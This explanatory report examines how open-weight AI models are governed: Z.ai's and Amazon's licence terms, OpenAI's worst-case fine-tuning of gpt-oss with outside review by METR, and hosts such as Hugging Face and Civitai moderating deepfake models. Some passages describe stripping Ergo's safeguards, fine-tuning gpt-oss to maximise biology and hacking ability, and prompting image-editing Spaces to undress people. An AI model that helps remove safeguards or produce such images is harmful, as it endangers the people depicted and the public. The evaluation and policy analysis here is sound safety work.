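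The condition applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months. A company runs such a business if it lets customers run or fine-tune models with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Companies that meet both criteria must pass a security review by Z.ai before making any commercial use of GLM-5.3.

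Z.ai determines the scope and method of the review. It could ask, for example, how a host detects customers who are planning attacks or whether the host keeps Z.ai's safeguards switched on. Companies have no published test to prepare for, and a company that fails can complain only to Z.ai. An outside body could have conducted the review, or Z.ai could at least have referred to a published standard.

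The definition of the business excludes services that only pass requests on to models hosted by others, and products that build the model into particular features. A carmaker that puts GLM-5.3 into a voice assistant would therefore not need a review, however large its revenue.

The exceptions' effect is less clear for a company such as Microsoft, which sells office software as well as access to many models through its cloud service. According to noze and KIberblick, whether the clause applies depends on a company's type of business, and if it does, it covers all of the company's commercial use of GLM-5.3. Taken literally, this would require Microsoft to get Z.ai's approval even for its own programmers to use the model. Z.ai may not have intended this, but it would also be the one interpreting the clause.

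For nearly everyone else, the licence works like MIT. It has no list of forbidden uses, so the employer who searches staff emails for signs of depression could also use GLM-5.3. As noze observes, the clause still keeps the licence outside the Open Source Definition, because one kind of use depends on someone's discretion. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as GLM-5.3.

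### Safety or sales

The clause could be a safety measure. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick notes that even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes. Few people own a computer that can run it, so most will use it through a host. A large cloud company could quickly offer the model to millions of existing customers, and a review beforehand might catch weak safeguards. Large companies are also the most likely to obey a licence. The timing also fits, since Z.ai introduced the condition with the model whose hacking skills had worried the company and left it off the smaller model.

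But the clause targets the wrong companies for this purpose. The largest cloud providers already have security teams and reputations to lose. A host with five employees and no monitoring can offer GLM-5.3 without any review, and a criminal gang would surely prefer that host. The gang could also download the weights. KIberblick calculates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a moderately compressed version. It adds that anyone with that much equipment could have paid $20 for access to a commercial model instead, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. However, a commercial provider can cut off attackers by closing their accounts, which isn't possible once they have downloaded the weights.

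The commercial explanation is that the review protects Z.ai's main source of income. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* puts Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $142 million, 86% of it from its own platform and cloud business. Z.ai made a net loss of $308 million. If Amazon or Microsoft hosted GLM-5.3, customers could buy it from a supplier they already used, and Z.ai would get nothing. A review with no fixed standard lets Z.ai refuse, delay or ask for a share of the income.

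There is some evidence against this explanation too. The clause doesn't apply to the many smaller hosts that also compete with Z.ai. A company that mainly wanted to be paid could have set a much lower threshold and asked for money openly, as the American developer Liquid AI does. Liquid AI's *LFM License* ends a company's right to use its models commercially once the company's annual revenue exceeds $10 million, and one stated purpose is to preserve the ability to charge enterprises.

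Z.ai may well have had both motives. The delay is fairly good evidence that Z.ai took the danger seriously, because it applied to everyone and postponed a release that customers wanted. The clause is much weaker evidence, because it does little to stop attackers and gives Z.ai discretion over the companies that could take most of its business. The safety explanation would be easier to believe if Z.ai published the standard for the review or let somebody else conduct the review.

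### Amazon's terms for Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a large open-weight model built mainly for programming and long unsupervised tasks. Amazon (2026) says it published the weights because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data.

Ergo's licence combines a condition on hosts with an acceptable use policy. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that people may use, alter and sell the model if they include the licence with every copy. A company that offers Ergo as a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon if its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. As with GLM-5.3, this total includes revenue unrelated to AI.

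| Licence | Whom the condition affects | Revenue threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI's LFM licence | Commercial users | $10 million | The right to commercial use ends |
| Ergo | Hosts | $20 million | The host needs a contract with Amazon |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts | $10 billion | The host must pass Z.ai's security review |

Amazon's $20 million threshold is 500 times lower than Z.ai's $10 billion threshold, and Amazon does not present it as a safety measure. It probably serves to protect Amazon's sales of access to Ergo through its own cloud service. Each company earns more than the other's threshold, so Z.ai would need a contract to host Ergo, and Amazon would need to pass Z.ai's review to host GLM-5.3.

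The acceptable use policy has the usual bans, such as those on fraud and attacking other people's systems. When users apply Ergo to decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and notices to the people who use the product. Unlike BLOOM's ban on medical advice, these terms allow a clinic to use Ergo under human oversight, though Amazon can't check that oversight.

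Amazon also says that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for the uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. KIberblick takes this to mean that a company that builds such a product does so entirely at its own risk. Amazon therefore used legislators' list of dangerous uses to limit its own responsibility. That spares Amazon from drawing up a list, but it does not help a recruitment firm find out how well Ergo judges applicants. Amazon is in a much better position to test that than most recruitment firms.

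The policy also forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. By 2 December, one day after the release, versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face.

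## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the role of outside experts

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, with almost no use restrictions. It focused instead on the decision to release them, by trying to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the larger model. It also asked outside experts to criticise its methods.

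### A policy of two sentences

OpenAI released both models under Apache 2.0 and added a two-sentence *USAGE POLICY*. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The second contains the only obligation, to "comply with all applicable law".

Users already had to do that. At most, the policy means that a crime also breaches OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI would have as much trouble suing over those terms as any other developer. The company is much stricter about the models on its own servers. As of October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* for its services forbade academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automating important decisions in areas like insurance or migration without human review. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT therefore breaks OpenAI's rules, while one who does the same with gpt-oss-20b on a laptop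 usually breaks only the university's.

A clinic that keeps its patient records on site could use gpt-oss-120b to advise patients. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but the card isn't binding, so the clinic only has to follow health law. The advantage over BLOOM's flat ban on medical advice is that if a country allows clinics to use AI for diagnosis under supervision, they can use gpt-oss that way without anyone rewriting a licence. But where no law covers a harmful use, such as searching staff emails for signs of depression, OpenAI's policy adds no restriction.

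OpenAI does not run gpt-oss on its own servers, and it acknowledges in the model card that the people and companies who run the model will "make and implement their own decisions" about safety.

### Testing for the worst case

OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level called High for each type of danger it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the open models needed more safety tests before release, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

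Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the published version, which other people can alter. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They considered a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few outsiders could match, and did not release the altered models.

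The table shows how the altered models did on some of the tests. Each percentile score is the score that only a fifth of the experts beat.

| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | about 20% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
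| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Lower |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower |
| Attacking five simulated computer networks | None | 0% without hints |

The model was strong on biology knowledge but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model often ran out of time, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach. These are general weaknesses that training on a few hundred more hacking puzzles doesn't fix.

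Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the others, and the cybersecurity version never scored higher than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the extra training.

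OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open-weight models in general more dangerous. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. But two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during OpenAI's testing and did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open models but would not significantly advance what such models could do.

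This comparison put gpt-oss at a disadvantage in one way, because Wallace and colleagues did not give its rivals the same extra training. But it also made gpt-oss more acceptable to publish because other developers had published first. If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing even though each release adds only a little. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and said developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

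OpenAI's estimate of the absolute risk was also uncertain. Its researchers had a fairly small amount of specialist training data and gave the model simple tools, so someone better equipped might get more harmful help from it. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Still, this was a much more serious attempt to measure misuse than counting refusals, and an outside body could not have done it before release without OpenAI's help.

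### What OpenAI asked the experts

OpenAI consulted the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company sent them an early draft of the paper with unpublished details of the training data, and held a one-hour question-and-answer session.

METR (2025) describes the review's scope as "intentionally narrow". Reviewers could suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, but only if the suggestions concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. The early results METR saw came from o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. OpenAI also did not ask METR what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for good reasons and then published a version that others could misuse.

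METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. News outlets accurately reported that external experts had reviewed the methodology, but readers could easily conclude that the experts had approved the release.

OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on errors in laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test, and wrote the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers no model could have found online. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, says OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, while its own table shows eight.

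OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best one, but OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little benefit. Another was to measure how much an open model could help someone whose requests closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so it would learn little from the comparison about malicious requests.

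The remaining recommendation was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that it provided evidence the other tests didn't and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope. METR notes that o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. If a model counts as High once it beats the experts on every test, dropping this one would have moved o3 into that category, and OpenAI was using o3 as its example of a model below High.

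Outsiders cannot tell whether that would have happened, because OpenAI has not published the scores that count as High. METR had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally before testing, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR therefore considers this urgent recommendation only partially addressed. It would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models, or at least show updated ones to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

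OpenAI does not say in the model card who made the final decision to publish. The Safety Advisory Group judged the test results, and none of the outside experts had a vote.

### Two later releases

OpenAI did not repeat this procedure for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of modified gpt-oss models it released with open weights in October 2025. The models label text according to a policy the user supplies, such as a forum's rules on harassment. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data, and so decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied. This is reasonable, since someone intending harm would probably gain little by starting from these models instead of the originals. But OpenAI mentions no outside review of that decision.

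In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks names, addresses, passwords and other private details in a document so that people can remove them. It is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has no section on worst-case misuse. The card's examples of misuse all involve relying on the model too much, such as assuming that whatever it leaves unmarked is safe to publish. But a thief could also use the model to find passwords and home addresses in stolen files, and a privacy expert from outside the company might have thought of that risk.

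Neither release shows what OpenAI would do with a much stronger model. OpenAI now considers its leading closed models more dangerous than anything it tested for gpt-oss. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates that family of models High for both biology and cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of such a model, it could no longer say the model was below High. It would have to decide whether the benefits were worth the danger, and advice about test methods would not settle that.

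### From advice to a veto

OpenAI was free to reject advice from the experts who reviewed gpt-oss, but their advice still improved the tests. This arrangement works well when a developer wants accurate results and the reviewers know something it doesn't. It is less reliable when the developer would prefer a particular result, for instance because it has already announced the model.

Reviewers would have more influence if they could publish their findings without the developer's permission. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. METR says that its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. The comparison concerned the thresholds, the issue that METR was least satisfied with.

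Lucas Sato, writing for METR about its similar report on GPT-5, considers this kind of review by OpenAI reasonable because the report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That seems fair, but then nobody should treat these reports as oversight. Developers have good reasons to keep some material private, such as trade secrets and hazardous biological details. An agreement could limit them to removing such material and let the reviewers say where something is missing.

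Reviewers could also have the power to delay a release. This would matter most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw if a late test turns out badly. OpenAI's 14-day limit excluded any test that would take longer, however informative. A reviewer with the power to delay could have insisted on, say, a two-month test of whether gpt-oss helped students carry out harmless laboratory work. Governments can already obtain delays. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, a closed model, at the US government's request. The power to delay would need a time limit, or reviewers could block a model by never finishing their tests.

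A veto would change the reviewers' job more than either of these. They would have to weigh the danger against benefits such as private medical software for hospitals and cheap models for poorer countries. METR deliberately stayed out of that question. Biologists can say how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk the public should accept. Reviewers might also be too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but hardly thank them for a useful release. So a veto needs public criteria and a way to appeal, and it probably belongs with a body that answers to voters. Even then, it would not stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model.

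### A tiered release scheme

Özcan and colleagues finished *Beyond the Binary* a few days before gpt-oss came out, and posted it on a public archive in February 2026. They thought OpenAI's decision to delay the model for more tests might set an important precedent, but pointed out that the decision was voluntary and had "no external oversight". They proposed that outside institutions set the risk thresholds, and that developers release each model only as openly as the evidence of its safety allows.

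Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would lead work on thresholds and test methods. They could use safety cases, which set out precise claims about a model's safety, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would work with the institutes continually instead of commenting once. Özcan and colleagues give the example of the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on new chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention.

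Under this scheme, anyone could still download most models. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, as with UK Biobank's health data. Other people could use it in a sandbox, a controlled system that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at designing vaccines but also crosses the threshold for biological weapons. A university vaccine laboratory could apply for the weights if it showed it could keep them secure. A student elsewhere might get access to the sandbox, and a hobbyist would probably get nothing. Based on OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss would presumably still have been released to everyone, but OpenAI would not have chosen the threshold.

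The weakest part of the scheme is letting approved researchers download the weights. A single leak would have much the same effect as publication, and Meta's failed attempt to remove unofficial copies of Llama shows how hard a leak is to reverse. The sandbox is safer because the weights stay inside it, but it loses much of what makes open-weight models useful, such as the freedom to run them privately.

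Setting the thresholds could also take a long time. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal international standards but expect them to arrive too slowly; the IEEE took five years to develop IEEE 2840. They want the institutes to start sooner and coordinate across borders, but acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. Even if independent experts set the thresholds, a developer would be bound by them only if it had agreed to them or a government required them.

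### Paying and choosing the reviewers

If developers hire and pay reviewers directly, a reviewer that fails one model may lose the next contract. A government could instead charge every developer a fee and assign the reviewers itself.

But reviewers depend on developers for access as well as money. METR could see only what OpenAI chose to share, and a reviewer who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. A legal right of access would therefore protect reviewers' independence better than public funding alone. Developers would worry about leaks, but reviewers could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

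Expertise is a harder problem. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training methods and a large supply of computing power, and a public institute that repeated their experiment without these might produce a weaker model and underestimate the danger. It is probably best for the developer to run the experiments and for outsiders to specify them and set the thresholds beforehand. The institute would then need people who can recognise when the developer hasn't tried hard enough, and such people are easier to find than people who can do better than OpenAI.

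The choice of experts can also affect the answer. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon still took substantial expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for biological design and were fairly reassuring, whereas RAND looked at language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. A government that consulted only one of them might misjudge how urgent the problem was. It could reduce this risk by deciding which threats it wants assessed before choosing the experts.

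### Asking the public

Some questions about AI models don't have expert answers, and Anthropic has tried putting a few of them to the public. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model to follow the rules that had broad support. Only about half of the ideas in those rules overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written for its own models.

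This method would suit some decisions about open-weight models better than others. Most people do not know what score on a virology test should worry them, but they can say whether a chatbot should write political propaganda. They could also say whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of biological attacks in return for free models that hospitals can run privately. OpenAI had to make that trade-off for gpt-oss and did not ask the reviewers about it.

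Anthropic still chose the participants and the question, and it had no duty to use the answers. All the participants were American, although people all over the world use these models. Users could also train the public's rules out of an open-weight model as easily as they could a developer's rules.

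## Hugging Face, Civitai and the cloud companies as rule-makers

Most people get open-weight models from a host, such as Hugging Face or a cloud company, rather than directly from the developer. Hosts can therefore refuse to carry a model that its developer wanted to publish, and many also write their own rules.

### What a host can do

A man might fine-tune an open-weight image generator on photographs of a former colleague so that it makes nude pictures of her, then upload the altered model to a host. The developer of the original model will probably never hear about it, but the host can delete the file and close his account.

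Hosts also have milder options, which they generally prefer when a model has any good use, according to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). They can leave the model out of search results, switch off the demonstration on its page, or make people sign in and accept a licence before downloading. This sign-in step would help a developer prove in court that a user had agreed to the terms. But hosts don't verify the contact details people give, so Gorwa and Veale suspect the step may be "friction theatre" more than real prevention.

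A host has much more control when it runs the model on its own servers, which is presumably why Z.ai singled out the largest hosts for a security review. It can watch for forbidden requests, block them and cut off the customer, much as the developer of a closed model can. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop the non-profit held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024, says that these hosts should monitor use directly but may be unable to monitor copies run elsewhere. Anyone who downloaded the colleague's model before the host deleted it can keep making pictures of her.

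### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for far-right hatred. A bot using the model then posted on the same forum more than 30,000 times without telling users there that it was a machine.

The complaints on Hugging Face came mainly from other researchers. In KCramer's thread *Decision to Post*, one person said they had tried the demo four times with harmless tweets and got back a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A doctor who researched safety proposed a registration system like those for medical data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked for an example of a harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with other free models,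 such as GPT-2.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the bot but at first kept the model available, provided its page carried warnings and the demonstration stayed off. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study the worst parts of the web, and pointed out that it had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Other commenters replied that the downloadable model was more dangerous than the demonstration, because anyone who had it could automate thousands of posts. People had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

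The company then rushed out a feature that restricted access to the model, and soon blocked downloads altogether. In ykilcher's thread *Conditions for availability*, a staff member announced that the block was indefinite. The staff saw some value in the research but "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research.

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, so its staff made the rule as they applied it. They were unusually open about this, explaining how they had weighed reproducible research against the spread of racism and sexism, and Kilcher and the critics could reply. But other people already had the files by the time the staff decided. Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and the staff member admitted that they should have asked for a delay while they thought about it.

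One user had put the model on the Internet Archive, and others were sharing it by torrent, a method that spreads a file across many people's computers. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to other sources for the model on its page and to remove the codes people could use to check a torrent copy. It also recommended keeping the discussion public, but the discussion contains both the links and the codes, so anyone who reads why the company blocked GPT-4chan can also find out where to get it.

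### Written rules and Xi Jinping's singing voice

Hugging Face's terms of service from May 2021 let it remove anything "at our sole discretion". Gorwa and Veale trace how it replaced this with more detailed rules. In August 2022 it published guidelines for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited discussion. In June 2023 it adopted one list of prohibited content for everything. The list forbids, among other things, sexual content without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, and content that breaks "an applicable License".

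The item on licences lets Hugging Face enforce use restrictions that developers rarely enforce themselves. A host can delete a file without going to court, but it has to interpret every licence that anyone attaches to a model, including badly written ones.

In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that made audio of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Its staff cited the licence of the model's underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities". The company at first hid who had requested the removal. After journalists reported on the case, it released part of the request and attributed it to the rights holder, though Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether official pressure was behind it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden were still available.

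Many countries would treat a depiction of Xi Jinping singing as legitimate satire. Here, a programmer's dislike of politics, or perhaps someone else's decision to invoke it, determined what people everywhere could download from the largest model platform. GitHub had apparently refused to remove similar tools worldwide when the Chinese authorities complained in 2021. Gorwa and Veale recommend that hosts enforce only licences from an approved list, whose terms are clear enough to apply.

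GitHub has also had trouble deciding what to allow. In 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software, although security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists. The removal looked self-interested to some of them because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against malware tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting its users it adopted a narrower one, focused on attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. In 2020 it had also removed a program for downloading YouTube videos at the request of the American recording industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice, then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands.

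Few hosts could afford that, and models are harder to judge than most of what people upload. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model, perhaps many times, to find out what it can produce. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that would tell people who complain about a model which tests to run and what to submit. They also want independent appeal routes. They expect even well-meaning hosts to struggle without such help.

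### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, which went online in late 2022, specialises in altered versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Visitors can see sample pictures from each model and make images on the site. Its staff admitted early on that they had copied standard terms of service and that "none of us are lawyers". In mid-2023 Civitai banned sexual or suggestive images of real people, but it sent models for human review only if the uploader had labelled them as depicting a real person or a minor. Someone who planned to break the ban would probably not have added that label.

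Users prepared for removals by downloading models they liked. One described spending an hour saving all the celebrity models. In 2024 Civitai made this easier with Vault, a storage feature that lets users keep models after the site deletes them.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 under pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card transactions for websites. The site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

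The changes were not enough to keep Civitai's card payments. In May, Civitai (2025) announced that on the 23rd it would stop accepting cards for memberships and "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images. On 22 May, in *Policy Update* (2025), it announced the removal of all models and images of real people, "regardless of context or rating". It said the removal was required for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished within the week. It also cited new American and European laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

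Civitai's ban covered a great deal of harmful material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, examined how people used Civitai and Hugging Face to share models that imitate real people. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed Civitai's decision and expected it to remove all 35,000 models in the study. But the ban also covered a portrait of a fully clothed politician.

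Civitai also enforced a developer's rule that summer. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would withdraw the company's core models from its image generator on 30 July. Stability AI did not have to sue anyone or trace users, but people who had the models on their own computers could still ignore the rule.

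### What the payment companies knew

A payment company can make a decision like this without knowing much about AI models. Civitai's explanation was that some payment companies class generative AI sites as high-risk, especially sites that allow users' sexual content, "even when it's legal and moderated". If so, the company objected to a type of business and didn't need to test a model or find out whether the person it depicted had agreed.

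Civitai had an obvious interest in blaming someone else's policy. 404 Media had reported repeatedly that people were using the site to make sexual images without consent, so a payment company could have learned about the problem from the news, but not which of the site's many thousands of models were responsible. A ban on every real person's likeness suggests that the payment companies weren't trying to distinguish between the models.

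Payment companies answer mainly to their owners, the banks and card networks they work with, and financial regulators. The colleague in the nude pictures is not their customer and could not ask them for help before they acted, and an artist who lost a harmless portrait model could not appeal to them afterwards. Civitai could negotiate, but from a weak position, because it needed their services to sell memberships. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls such companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online, and reports that a rival site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure.

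Their influence protected people whom Civitai had failed to protect for two years, but it did not distinguish very carefully between consensual and abusive content. Civitai later turned Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content, into a separate service where customers could pay by card. Civitai said that even payment processors that specialise in high-risk businesses have strict requirements. Adults who make erotic pictures of invented characters therefore have more trouble paying than before, although their pictures use nobody's likeness. Klyman also warns that bans on sexual content prevent sex workers from making images of themselves, which could leave the market to people who make such images without permission.

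### Models that remain available

Some of the models that Civitai banned turned up on Hugging Face. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them there. Since 2023, Hugging Face's rules had prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, so it had grounds to remove them. When Transformer asked about such models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokesperson invited the publication to report any it knew of. Transformer sent the addresses, and Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all.

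People can misuse a model without downloading it. Hugging Face offers Spaces, small programs that let anyone use a model in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to inspect the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the results for forbidden content, and none checked the user's request or picture. The researchers, who work with the watchdog AI Forensics, then prompted nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

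Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. Of the 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a picture, and 95% of those targets were women. About one sexual request in 15, or roughly 50 in the week, targeted a minor.

The researchers consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. But it could be too high, since people who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and they relied on another AI model to classify most of the requests. Still, the lack of checks would look reasonable only if the true figure were much lower.

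In this case the copies are within Hugging Face's reach, because Spaces run on its own servers. Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue demanding an explanation. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, cites a news report that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the platform.

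That may be true of the whole platform, since a Space can be almost any kind of program. It is less convincing for image-editing Spaces, because the few creators who checked results mostly used a free tool that comes with Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face could refuse to promote image-editing Spaces that lack a similar tool. Hassan also asked the company to say how responsibility for preventing misuse is divided between itself, the operator of a Space and the model's developer.

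### Seven developers on Amazon's platform

Cloud companies can enforce rules more easily because they usually know who their customers are. But they offer models from many developers, each with its own rules. Klyman measured how far these rules differed in April 2024, scoring each pair of policies by the share of the 127 restrictions that both include or both leave out.

Amazon's cloud service distributed its own models and those of AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. Anthropic's policy had a similarity score below 0.6 with each of the other six companies' policies, so it differed from each of them on at least 51 restrictions.

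Anthropic's policy was the longest, with 69 restrictions, but that is only part of the reason. Meta's policy had 44. If Anthropic's had included all of those and 25 more, the two would have scored 0.80. For the score to fall below 0.6, Anthropic's policy must have left out at least 13 of Meta's restrictions, and Meta's at least 38 of Anthropic's.

The measure probably exaggerates some disagreements, because Klyman treated two restrictions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical. It can also make policies look more alike than they are, because it counts a restriction missing from both as agreement. The Technology Innovation Institute had six restrictions and Together, an American AI company, had seven, so their policies would have scored about 0.90 even if they had no restrictions in common.

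Some of the differences matter to customers, though. Anthropic and Cohere prohibited political content such as campaign material, while Meta and Amazon did not. A campaign manager with an Amazon account could therefore use Llama to draft a leaflet, but would break Anthropic's rules by using Claude to do so.

Amazon could build separate filters for each developer's policy, but Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had done this and doubted that they had the expertise to enforce rules stricter than their own. Amazon could instead apply the strictest rule on each subject to every model. The campaign manager would then lose Llama too, even though Meta had no objection. Klyman would like developers to agree on more of their restrictions, which would help cloud companies and make it easier for users to remember what they may do.

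### Responsibility and control

Because so many parties can act, an attractive solution is to make each one responsible for what it controls. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues for this in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). One of his comparisons is with drunk driving, where the driver, the carmaker and the bar each have a separate chance to prevent an injury. Drivers must stay below a legal alcohol limit, carmakers must meet safety standards, and in many American states a bar is liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone.

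Partnership on AI had already drawn up a more detailed division of the work. The table shows part of it.

| Task | Main responsibility | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Developers | Firms that adapt models |
| Test for misuse | Developers | Firms that adapt models or build products |
| Publish a licence with use restrictions | Developers | None listed |
| Moderate the models on a platform | Hosts | None listed |
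| Add safeguards for a particular use | Firms that adapt models or build products | None listed |
| Monitor misuse | Developers and firms that build products | Hosts and firms that adapt models |
| Act against users who break the rules | Hosts and firms that build products | None listed |

Under this scheme, the developer of the image generator should have kept harmful material out of the training data, which might have made the man's model worse at generating nudity. The company hosting the model should remove it once the host learns its purpose. If somebody builds an app on a copy, the app should detect such pictures and let people report them. None of these steps is reliable by itself, but the man would have to get past all of them.

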